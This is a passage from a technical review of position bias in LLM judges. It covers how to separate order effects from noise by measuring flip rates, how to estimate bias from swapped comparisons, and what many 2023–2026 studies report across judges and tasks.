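
A flip rate combines noise, position bias and the difficulty of the pairs, and noise alone can make it high. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an average of 14% of pairwise verdicts changed when the researchers reran the same comparison.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, work out how far noise can go. For an unbiased judge that independently picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, like the earlier one with p = 0.7, they get:

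flip rate from noise = 2p(1 − p) ≤ 50%

The maximum comes at p = 0.5, when the judge is guessing. Averaging over pairs with different values of p can't exceed 50% either. At the other extreme, for a judge that ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability q, like the earlier one with q = 0.9, they get:

flip rate from slot-following = q² + (1 − q)² ≥ 50%

A flip rate clearly above 50% rules out pure noise. Awuni and colleagues had four open-weight judges compare every pair in both orders, and the judge from the Gemma 2 family flipped on 78.8% of pairs. If it chose by slot alone, q would be about 0.88 or 0.12, because the formula gives the same flip rate for equally strong first-slot and second-slot preferences.

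A flip rate below 50% can't separate noise from position bias. The Llama 3.1 judge flipped on 47.3% of pairs and the Qwen 2.5 judge on 42.1%, which Awuni and colleagues say could come from noise or from a milder position bias. The direction of the flips helps distinguish the two. If both judges' flips were pure noise, half of them would favor the second slot. Given the overall flip rate of 55.4%, the four judges together could then have chosen the first slot at most about 67% of the time. They chose it 77.8% of the time, so noise can't explain all the flips of both judges, even allowing for a few ties.

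A low flip rate doesn't show that position bias is small, because the rate depends heavily on how close the pairs are. The judge in the example has the same β of 1 in every row below:

| Quality gap x | Better answer wins when first | Better answer wins when second | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 53.4% | 7.2% | 60.7% |
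| 0.4 | 80.2% | 35.4% | 51.8% | 7.0% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 13.3% |

An evaluator who tests this judge on lopsided pairs will find a flip rate of 13% and may think the judge is safe for comparing two similar models, where the rate would be about 60%. The first-slot rate also depends on the pairs tested, falling from 73.1% in the top row to 55.1% in the bottom row.

A judge can also have similar flip rates on two tasks but different position biases. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, used Jev, a typed decision model, to repeat published political science studies that compare pairs of texts. The flip rate was 8.8% in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first, the model favoured the second slot by 0.036 on the probability scale. In the second, it showed almost no preference (0.003). A replay of 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the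 time, so chance accounts for few of these flips. In the second study, swapping the texts apparently changed some verdicts in each direction, and the changes nearly cancelled.

### Subtracting what repetition changes

Lukassen and colleagues separate order from chance by subtraction. They send each starting prompt twice and the swapped prompt once. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition, and the robustness rate is the share that stay the same after the swap. The "excess" is the difference:

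excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

This excess is the flip rate minus the share of verdicts that change on plain repetition. Two of their judges had similar flip rates. Qwen3.8-27B changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap, and Clef, a typed decision model built on it, changed 14%. But Qwen3.8-27B also changed 9% of its verdicts on repetition, while Clef changed none. Clef therefore has the larger order effect, with an excess of 14 verdicts per 100 compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B.

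If order doesn't matter, a swapped prompt is just another repetition. To test whether an excess could be chance, the researchers therefore shuffle the labels "repeated" and "swapped" at random within each pair and recompute the excess, repeating this 10,000 times. If few shuffles produce an excess at least as large as the observed one, chance is a poor explanation.

The excess tends to understate the order effect, because a random change can undo a change caused by the swap. Lukassen and colleagues give an example in which a cue changes 20 verdicts in 100 and chance changes 10. Chance reverses 2 of the 20 and changes 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts end up changed. Subtracting the 10 changes due to chance leaves an excess of 16, although the cue changed 20. They show that the excess never overstates the effect as long as chance changes as many verdicts after a swap as on a repetition.

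The shortfall is large for noisy judges. If verdicts are independent and the starting order is random, the expected excess for a pair is the square of the difference between an answer's win rates in the two slots. In the worked example that is (0.802 − 0.354)² = 0.20, so a 45-point difference in win rate produces an excess of only 20 verdicts per 100. One advantage of squaring is that pairs that lean towards the first slot and pairs that lean towards the second both add to the excess, whereas they cancel out in the first-slot rate.

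### Estimating β from the flips

The last table contains a regularity. In every row, the first slot wins twice about 7.4 times as often as the second slot does, and 7.4 is e². This follows from the model. The odds of choosing X are exp(x + β) when X comes first and exp(x − β) when it comes second. For independent verdicts:

P(first slot twice) / P(second slot twice) = exp(x + β) / exp(x − β) = exp(2β)

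The quality gap cancels, so the ratio is the same for close pairs and lopsided ones, and an evaluator can add up the flips from all pairs without knowing any of the gaps:

β ≈ ½ × ln(number of first-slot flips / number of second-slot flips)

With 1,000 pairs like the one in the example, the expected counts are 518 and 70, and half the logarithm of 518/70 is 1.0. The net first-slot preference D is then tanh(0.5) = 0.46, so the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 73% of the time and the second 27%.

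The formula leaves out pairs with a consistent winner. When X wins in both orders, it is usually because X is better by some unknown amount, and the result can't be used to estimate β without knowing that amount. Liu and colleagues reach the same estimate as a special case of conditional logistic regression, which can also handle several verdicts per order. In their data, 2,635 of 4,201 groups of matched judgments were informative about β.

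If every flip goes to one slot, the formula divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero, and the estimate is infinite. Liu and colleagues apply a standard correction, which amounts to adding half a flip to each count when the judge gives one verdict per order. With thirty first-slot flips and no second-slot flips, the corrected estimate is ½ × ln(30.5/0.5), or about 2.1.

When a judge reports probabilities, one pair is enough in principle. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that the log-odds from both orders identify the position effect. In the example the log-odds of choosing X are 1.4 and −0.6. Half their difference is β, which is 1, and half their sum is x, which is 0.4. (Zhang and colleagues define their own β on a scale half as large, so their figures need doubling before any comparison.)

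The assumption of independent verdicts may not hold, since many judges hardly ever change a verdict when asked again. For example, a judge with no randomness might pick the first answer unless the second is better by more than 0.1. It would flip only on pairs with a gap below 0.1, and every flip would favor the first slot. The formula would then give an infinite β, even though the bias affects only near-ties. For a very stable judge, the ratio of flips is good evidence of the bias's direction but weaker evidence of its size, so it is best reported with the flip rate.

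### How a fixed order hides the bias

An evaluator who uses only one order can't separate the quality gap from position bias. If a judge picks X 80.2% of the time when X comes first, the log-odds are 1.4. That could come from a quality gap of 1.4 and no bias, from equal answers and a β of 1.4, or from any other combination with the same sum. More data in the same order makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate its parts. Denney and DiGiuseppe declined to compare Jev's position bias with that of the language models in the published studies because each of those models had run in a single order.

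The problem is worst when the order depends on quality. CALM, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues published in 2025, tests LLM judges for twelve biases, including position bias. Lukassen and colleagues found that the better answer always comes first in its released data, and they found no report that the answers were shuffled before judging. On such data, the judge in the example would be 80.2% accurate, although its average accuracy over both orders is 57.8%. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%, and one that tends to prefer the second would look less accurate than it is.

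CALM's test for position bias swaps the answers, so it can detect a judge that favors one position. But the bias can still distort accuracy figures and any ranking of judges that relies on them, so Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the data to put the better answer first in half of the items.

### How many pairs and how many prompts

Precision depends more on the number of flips than on the number of pairs, and the rarer kind of flip matters most. If *a* pairs flip to the first slot and *b* flip to the second, the standard error of the estimated β is about ½ × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). In the worked example, 100 pairs give about 52 flips to the first slot and 7 to the second, so the 95% margin of error is ±0.4. Halving that margin takes 400 pairs.

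Detecting a small bias takes far more data. A β of 0.1 means that the judge picks the first of two equal answers 52.5% of the time, and 400 flips are barely enough to distinguish that from zero. If the judge flips on one pair in ten, getting 400 flips takes 4,000 pairs. Adding pairs of answers that are close in quality produces more flips for the same money, but the flip rate then no longer reflects ordinary use.

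The excess is easier to measure when the effect is large. Lukassen and colleagues used 439 pairs and got 95% intervals of 17 to 25 verdicts per 100 for GPT-4o and 2 to 9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. They call a judge biased only if the whole interval lies above 5. GPT-4o meets that standard, but the interval for Claude Haiku 5.5 includes 5, so its true excess could be above or below the threshold.

All these margins assume that the pairs are independent, and they often aren't. Evaluators tend to reuse a prompt for many pairs of models and several judges, and an ambiguous prompt makes all of its comparisons harder. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments from only 194 prompts, 48 on each. If judgments on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the usual survey formula would divide the sample size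 by 1 + 47 × 0.1 = 5.7, leaving the equivalent of about 1,600 independent judgments.

Liu and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true chance of one model beating another. Their 95% intervals for that chance contained the true value only 83–84% of the time when they treated judgments as independent, but 94–95% of the time when they grouped judgments by prompt. A simple way to group them is to resample whole prompts when computing an interval, keeping together both orders, all repetitions and all judges for each prompt.

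With a fixed budget, adding new prompts is usually more useful than repeating judgments on the same ones. Ayyagari found that the uncertainty about neighbouring places on a leaderboard came mainly from the limited number of prompts, so most of it would have remained even with a perfectly repeatable judge.

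## How large order effects are in judges from 2023 to 2026

In studies from 2025 and 2026, swapping the order of two answers changed between 3% and 91% of verdicts. Part of that range comes from differences between judges, but the same judge can also change few verdicts on one kind of pair and many on another.

### Early findings

Researchers noticed order effects soon after they began using LLM judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced the test set MT-Bench and listed position bias among three biases of models that judge chat assistants. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) showed how much this bias could matter. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an open model. They could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of the 80 questions just by choosing the order of the answers.

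The study by Shi and colleagues, first released in 2024, was much larger, with 15 judges, 22 tasks, answers from about 40 models and more than 150,000 judgments. When shown the same answers in the same order, the capable judges repeated their verdicts too reliably for chance to explain why those verdicts flipped when the order was swapped. The position they favoured varied from task to task. The order effect depended on the gap in quality between the answers and hardly at all on their length.

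### Judges of 2024 and 2026 on the same pairs

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues gave old and new judges the same 439 pairs of answers from five public datasets for training chat models. Each pair has a preferred and a rejected answer. In one pair, the question is how far the assistant is from Paris. The preferred answer explains that an AI has no physical location, and the rejected one says only that it isn't sure. The researchers told every judge to ignore the order of the answers. The LLM judges wrote a short explanation before their verdict, while the typed decision models returned only probabilities.

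The table gives changed verdicts per 100. The excess is the first number minus the second, apart from rounding.

| Judge | Changed after swap | Changed on repetition | Excess (95% interval) | Favoured slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM judges of 2024** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 4 | 37 (32 to 42) | First |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 5 | 21 (17 to 25) | First |
| **LLM judges of 2026** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 (−1 to 3) | Neither |
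| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 2 | 3 (1 to 5) | Neither |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 (1 to 6) | Neither |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 | 9 | 6 (2 to 9) | Neither |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 9 | 6 (2 to 10) | First, slightly |
| **Typed decision models** | | | | |
| Perplexity Decider | 8 | 0 | 8 (5 to 10) | Neither |
| Jev | 10 | 2 | 8 (6 to 11) | Second |
| D1 | 13 | 0 | 12 (9 to 16) | First |
| Clef | 14 | 0 | 14 (11 to 17) | Second |
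| Solar Decide | 24 | 9 | 15 (11 to 20) | First |
| Kev | 19 | 0 | 19 (15 to 23) | Second |
| Clef Flash | 19 | 0 | 19 (16 to 23) | Second |
| Tev1 | 24 | 0 | 24 (20 to 29) | Second |

Almost all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's flips favored the first slot. Its flip rate was 41%, and moving an answer from first to second lowered that answer's share of the verdicts by about 39 points, so about 40 pairs in 100 flipped toward the first slot and only 1 toward the second. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 24 and 2.

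Swapping the order changed 8 in 100 of Perplexity Decider's verdicts, while repeating the comparison in the same order changed none. The judge favoured neither position, so its order effects cancelled out over the whole set.

All eight typed decision models have a larger excess than any LLM judge of 2026. These include Perplexity Decider, which, like Clef, is built on the LLM judge Qwen3.8-27B. At least seven of the eight models also stayed above the researchers' threshold for bias in each of two other request formats. Even when swapping the order didn't change the verdict, it moved the model's probability by more than 0.10 in roughly three in ten cases, which matters if a developer uses the probability as a reward.

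For the LLM judges, this is a large improvement in two years. But the datasets date from 2023 and 2024, and the judges may have seen some of the pairs in training. Many uses of a judge also involve harder choices than the one about Paris.

### Twenty-one judges in spring 2026

A larger comparison found more variation among recent models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers. They measured how far each judge's first-slot rate was from 50% on MT-Bench, where human experts had compared the answers. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

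Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was 8.3 points from an even split, and GPT-4o, released almost two years earlier, was 4.5 points away. Norman and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in GPT-5.4 and six other models to keep the comparison fair, so those models might be less biased in normal use.

Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for both bias and repeatability, Qwen 3 8B was the most biased and also the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself. A developer who chose a judge by repeatability alone would have picked the most biased one.

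The size of the order effect also depends on which pairs the judge compares. In Lukassen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's bias towards the first position works out to about 11 points on this scale, more than twice what Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench.

### Finding the flaw in an experiment

Much larger order effects appear when the judge has to assess scientific work. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can tell a sound experiment from a flawed one, a skill they would need to help with AI safety research. The researchers took 981 papers from leading machine learning conferences and had a model write up an experiment from each as a proposal. The model then made a second version with one methodological flaw, such as giving one of the competing methods more tuning than the other. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit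 changes 2% of the text.

Each judge saw 1,858 such pairs in both orders and had to pick the sounder design. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on about 66% of presentations but right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. It was right in exactly one order on 871 pairs (47%) and wrong in both on the remaining 10%. Most of its errors therefore came from changing its verdict when the order changed, rather than from consistently preferring the flawed design.

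The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored about 86–88% in each order and 78–79% in both orders, which implies that they flipped on roughly one pair in six. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the items, and its headline score uses Opus 5's answers for those items. When refusals are counted as errors, it scored 73.5% in both orders. The flip rate was 14% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% for GPT-5.4, 23% for Opus 4.7 and 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

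Three features of the test affect these numbers. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had already solved in both orders, so flips are more common in the test than among all the pairs they generated. They also sampled most models only once per order, so the flip rates include random variation between runs. This variation can't explain all the flips, because models that were right in only one order were usually right when the sound design came first. Opus 4.6 wrote the flawed versions and ran most of the automatic checks, so its own result may be atypical.

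Some pairs may also have no right answer. The researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% interval, 81% to 91%), based on reviews of 210 items by people with graduate training in machine learning. In the remaining pairs, the edit may not make the experiment clearly worse, so a judge has little reason to prefer either version. Such pairs could account for most of the strongest models' flips, but not most of Opus 4.6's. Even if Opus 4.6 flipped on all 14 invalid pairs in every 100, it would still have flipped on 33 of the 86 valid ones, or 38%.

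Scoring each proposal separately removes the order of the two proposals from the prompt, but it made the judges less accurate. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, the models rated each proposal from 0 to 100, and the researchers checked whether the sound one got the higher average. Every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate than in pairwise judging. Opus 5 was still the best at 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Opus 4.6 lost the least, which would make sense if order effects had lowered its pairwise score.

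### Two versions of one story

@LechMazur (2026) tested judges on texts that differ even less in quality. In this benchmark, described in an April 2026 thread, a model compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compares them again in the opposite order. The median model changed its choice on 45% of decisive pairs, presumably those in which it named a winner both times. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%.

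Guessing alone could produce the median flip rate of 45%, but not GPT-5.4's 66%, because noise can't raise the expected rate above 50%. If GPT-5.4 had ignored the stories and chosen only by slot, it would have had to pick its favoured slot about 78% of the time to reach 66%.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 show how little a judge's order bias on one test predicts its bias on another. Opus 4.6 was among the least biased judges on MT-Bench but flipped on nearly half of the experiment pairs. GPT-5.4 was much more biased on MT-Bench and the worst in Mazur's story test, yet it flipped on only 16% of the experiment pairs, which it judged at its highest reasoning setting.

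### Close pairs and distant pairs

Order should matter most when a judge sees little difference between the answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by changing the answers while keeping the questions and judges the same. They collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. The easy set came from six models of very different ability, and the hard set came entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared every pair within each set in both orders.

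| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

All 13 judges in the study were less consistent on the hard pairs. It made no difference that Gemini had written the answers, as Qwen3-4B's inconsistency rate changed by only 0.2 points when the researchers replaced them with another strong model's. These rates include repetition noise as well as order effects, and a judge also counted as inconsistent if it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

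Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate students compare pairs from 50 of the questions. The students were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. But different students saw the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and can't establish whether the LLM judges are more or less sensitive to order than people are.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used human ratings to measure the quality gap between the texts in each pair. They gave six small judges pairs drawn from 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and from 200 graded student essays. They then compared the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps to the quarter with the largest. The first two columns of numbers below are for the school texts.

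| Judge | Flips, closest quarter | Flips, most distant quarter | Flips to first slot, school texts | Flips to first slot, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% | 8% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% | 99% | 86% |

With essays too, every judge flipped more on close pairs. The direction of the flips was much less stable across tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini compared texts for readability, 97% of its flips favored the first slot, but when it compared essays, 97% favored the second. Both Ministral models reversed in the same way. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge that favors one slot on one task will favor the same slot on another.

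The probability that a typed decision model assigns to a verdict gives some evidence of how stable that verdict is. Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their bias tests, including position, and found that irrelevant changes flipped 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9.

### A hard task can look like a close pair

A particular judge can struggle to tell two answers apart even when they differ greatly in quality. In the experiment pairs, a change to 2% of the text may ruin the study, but a judge that doesn't understand what the change does has almost no basis for choosing.

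A judge's preference depends on its sensitivity multiplied by the quality gap, so low sensitivity has the same effect as a small gap. If a judge has a position effect β of 1 and the quality gap is 4, swapping the order flips its verdict about 5% of the time at a sensitivity of 1. At a sensitivity of 0.1, the gap counts for only 0.4, and the flip rate rises to 59% even though the position effect is the same.

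This also helps explain an odd result from Norman and colleagues. They compared flip rates on MT-Bench with those on JudgeBench, a harder test with 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, where the labels mark which answer is correct. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B went from 8% to 25%, and GPT-4o-mini from 13% to 38%, but the flip rates of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about 40%.

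Llama 3.3 70B matched 84% of the labels on MT-Bench but only 66% on JudgeBench, while Opus 4.6 matched 85% and 96%. A model that can check the mathematics can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, but the two may look about equally good to a model that can't. Whether a benchmark is "hard" or "easy" for order effects therefore depends on the judge.

Order effects depend on both how difficult the comparison is and how strongly the judge favors one position when it is uncertain. On the experiment pairs, swapping the order changed the verdict more often for Opus 4.6 than for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company.

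### When flips do little harm to a ranking

Brocai and Becker argue that evaluators worry too much about flips on close pairs. Putting two nearly equal texts in the wrong order hardly damages the ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a verdict for the weaker item raises the fitting penalty by exactly the difference between the two scores, so a wrong verdict adds 0.2 when the gap is 0.2 and 3 when the gap is 3.

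Their results support this for rankings with a wide range of quality. Across the six judges and two sets of texts, a judge's consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B picked the same winner in both orders on only 22% of pairs, and on the rest it always picked whichever text came first. Its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs.

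Gemma-3-4B could do this only because the researchers asked in both orders and counted each flip as a tie instead of a win for the text in the first slot. The argument is also weaker when all the items are close in quality, as on a leaderboard of the best current models. Brocai and Becker themselves say that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder.

### Judging work that people find hard to check

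Unreliable verdicts do less harm in a ranking, which combines many of them, than in a single decision. If a laboratory asks a judge which of two experiments to run, and the verdict flips when the proposals are swapped, the choice depended on their order. The same problem can arise on a large scale in training, when a developer uses a judge to compare several answers from one model. Such pairs resemble the hard pairs of Feng and colleagues, on which even Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent a quarter of the time.

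The swap test is especially useful for such work because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If a judge flips on 40% of the proposals it reviews, its users know that many of its verdicts are unreliable, even if they couldn't have found the proposals' flaws themselves. But they need to run the test on their own material, because a low flip rate on chat answers is weak evidence of a low rate on scientific proposals, as the results for Opus 4.6 show.

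Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a judge can be consistent and still wrong. Opus 5 chose the flawed experiment in both orders on about 6% of pairs, and swapping the proposals would not have exposed those errors. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often treated extra detail or common practice as a sign of rigour, even when it was part of the flaw, which can lead a judge to make the same wrong choice in both orders.

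On 896 difficult pairs of designs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in both orders more often when they were told in the prompt that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and more often still when they were told the type of flaw. Someone overseeing real research usually doesn't have that information. Real proposals can also have several weaknesses at once and rarely come with a matching sound version, so Ebadian and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as optimistic.

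## Why the order of answers changes a verdict

The usual template labels the first answer "A", so a position effect β estimated from ordinary swaps is the sum of a preference for a place in the text and a preference for a letter.

### A letter or a place

Four prompts are enough to separate the effect of an answer's place from the effect of its label. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out every combination of the two, so that each answer appears first as "A", first as "B", second as "A" and second as "B". The table applies this design to an invented judge comparing two equally good answers, X and Y. The judge has a slot effect of 0.8 towards the first place and a label effect of 0.3 towards "B".

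| First in the prompt | Second in the prompt | Log-odds of choosing X | X wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: X | B: Y | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 62% |
| B: X | A: Y | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 75% |
| A: Y | B: X | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 | 38% |
| B: Y | A: X | −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1 | 25% |

The ordinary swap compares the first and third rows and gives a β of 0.5. To isolate the slot effect, an evaluator averages over the labels. X's log-odds are then 0.8 when it comes first and −0.8 when it comes second. Averaging over the slots instead isolates the label effect, giving −0.3 when X has the label "A" and 0.3 when it has "B". If the label effect were 0.8 instead of 0.3, it would cancel the slot effect in the ordinary swap, and the judge would look unbiased until someone changed the labels.

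Li and colleagues report no consensus on whether an answer's label or its position has the larger effect. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a study for the Collective Intelligence Project, Padolsey tested eight models from 2025. On average, they chose the second option, labelled "Response B", about 61% of the time. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced this preference by 4 to 7 percentage points. If that reduction applies to the average, the letters account for between a third and two-thirds of the 11-point excess over an even split, and position accounts for the rest.

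The choice of labels can also change how often a judge flips. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) raised a small judge's flip rate from 73% to 91% just by replacing the labels X and Y with 1 and 2. Anyone who asks in both orders with fixed labels only needs to know the combined effect of label and position. Anyone hoping to solve the problem with better labels needs to know the two effects separately, because relabelling removes only the label effect.

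### Reading a verdict too early

Some evaluation tools take the verdict from the judge model's word scores instead of having it write a reply. A language model scores every possible next word, and the tool picks whichever of the two labels scores higher at the start of the reply. This always produces a verdict, even if the model would have written something else, such as the first line of an analysis.

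Villuri and colleagues compared this forced reading with the verdict in the judge's written reply. In 924 cases, three small Qwen3 judges would have started their reply with something other than a label in at least one of the two orders. The forced reading flipped in 89.7% of these cases and the written verdict in 47.5%. Forcing a verdict before these judges had reached one usually produced a vote for whichever answer came first, which accounted for 827 of the 829 forced flips.

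The judges' accuracy on these pairs was close to chance with or without waiting for the written reply, and guessing alone could produce a flip rate of 47.5%. The comparison also covers only one family of models, because the Llama and Phi judges in the study almost always began with a label.

The same three researchers ran another study, *Will the Judge Flip?*, in which four of these judges wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score before the verdict. Both studies used JudgeBench, so their flip rates are roughly comparable:

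| Judge | Flip rate, first letter of the reply | Flip rate, after brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 40.3% |

The second study left out 86 of the 620 pairs, mostly because at least one judge broke the required format. Even if all 86 had flipped, the rates in the last column would rise to between 41% and 57%, and each judge's rate would still be lower than in the middle column. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so reasoning is the likely but unproven cause of the drop.

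The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since they write nothing and all have a position bias. But the researchers say their design can't identify the cause. It could be the missing explanation, the training for decisions, the form of the request or the way the verdict is read out.

### Order effects in long reasoning

Order can still change a model's verdict when the model reasons for much longer. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict when the order was swapped on nearly half of the experiment pairs in *Tampered ML*. To test whether models that were right in only one order had just been lucky, Ebadian and colleagues collected 8,781 such cases from 19 models and had Opus 4.7 read the reasoning behind each correct verdict. Opus 4.7 judged that the reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered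 in 85.5% of all cases and 92% of those from Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 agreed with Opus 4.7 on 149 of the 160 cases it rechecked.

The judge usually produced the decisive argument in one order, but omitted it or gave it too little weight in the other. In one example, the flawed design excluded failures from a win rate. A model called this a red flag, then defended it when the order of the designs was reversed.

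The audit doesn't show that the argument came before the preference. A judge might favour the first design from the start and then produce the best argument for it. When the sound design comes first, the best argument is that its rival has a real flaw, so the reasoning would look just as good as if it had led to the preference.

Order also affected some models' confidence and reasoning when it didn't change the verdict, so an evaluator who counts only changed verdicts will miss these effects. Ebadian and colleagues looked at pairs that a model had judged correctly in both orders. Several models reported lower confidence and wrote more reasoning when the sound design came second. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5, and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For five models, the reasoning was longer even on pairs where the reported confidence stayed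 the same, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the loss of confidence.

Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model judges the sound one. This is plausible because most language models process text from left to right, so the first answer can affect how they read the second, but not the reverse.

In every model with adjustable reasoning effort, accuracy in both orders rose with more reasoning, although the gains shrank at the high end.

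### Signs of order effects inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally between reading the prompt and producing the next word. *Will the Judge Flip?* uses the activations from just before the verdict to predict whether swapping the two answers would change the winner. The predictor is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. It learns from pairs that the judge has compared in both orders, and can then make predictions for new pairs that the judge has compared in only one order.

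The researchers score the probe by how often it gives a higher risk to a pair that flips than to one that doesn't; guessing would score 0.5. On pairs held out from training, the scores ranged from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. A comparison predictor without access to the activations used the judge's stated confidence, the scores of the two labels, the lengths of the answers and the judge's choice. It scored 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B. The probes also worked on MT-Bench without retraining, scoring 0.69 to 0.85.

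The flips are unlikely to be due to chance. On 100 pairs, repeating the same prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Verdicts in the starting order also matched the reference answer less often on pairs that flipped (47–51%) than on stable pairs (60–69%).

A good enough probe could save an evaluator many second calls to the judge, but the study doesn't test how many, and a probe that scores 0.62 would miss a lot of flips. The method also needs access to activations, which rules out closed models. Above all, predicting flips successfully doesn't show that the judge uses the information the probe finds, because the activations might just reflect how hard the pair is to judge.

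To find causes, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this with 41 open-weight judges. They ranked the judges' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and switched off the top-ranked ones. This cut position bias by 33–54%, whereas switching off random heads cut it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so at least part of the mechanism isn't specific to one set of questions.

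The same study found that editing the activations a little over halfway through the network could change the verdict, but a direct readout recovered the verdict only about nine-tenths of the way through. By then, much of the bias has passed through several components. A common method ranks components by their direct contribution to the output, so it is a poor guide to which ones matter.

These results show that specific parts of a judge help cause its position bias. They leave roughly half or more of the bias unexplained, and they don't show why training produced such heads.

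### Telling a judge to ignore the order

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, but it is unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues included one in every request, and all eight typed decision models stayed biased. They didn't test the models without it, so it may have helped a little.

Li and colleagues compared prompts with and without an instruction to avoid position bias, ignore length and not favour particular labels. They used Fleiss's kappa to measure agreement between a judge's verdicts on rearranged versions of the same pair of answers, with 100 meaning perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. Averaged over three benchmarks, the instruction lowered agreement in five of six models. Agreement fell from 29 to 16 for Qwen-14B and from 41 to 35 for ChatGPT, but barely changed for GPT-4o. It rose by less than a point for Llama-3.1-8B.

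Padolsey found that an instruction to "avoid any position biases" increased the lean towards the second option by more than 5 points when the labels were (A) and (B). The same instruction had different effects with other labels. Part of the difficulty may be that a judge sees only one order at a time. Without its choice in the other order, it has no basis for deciding which way to correct or how far.

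*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two more elaborate versions on newer models. One warns the judge about the bias by name before it starts. The other has the judge check its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again. The table gives the share of 500 chatbot comparisons in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders.

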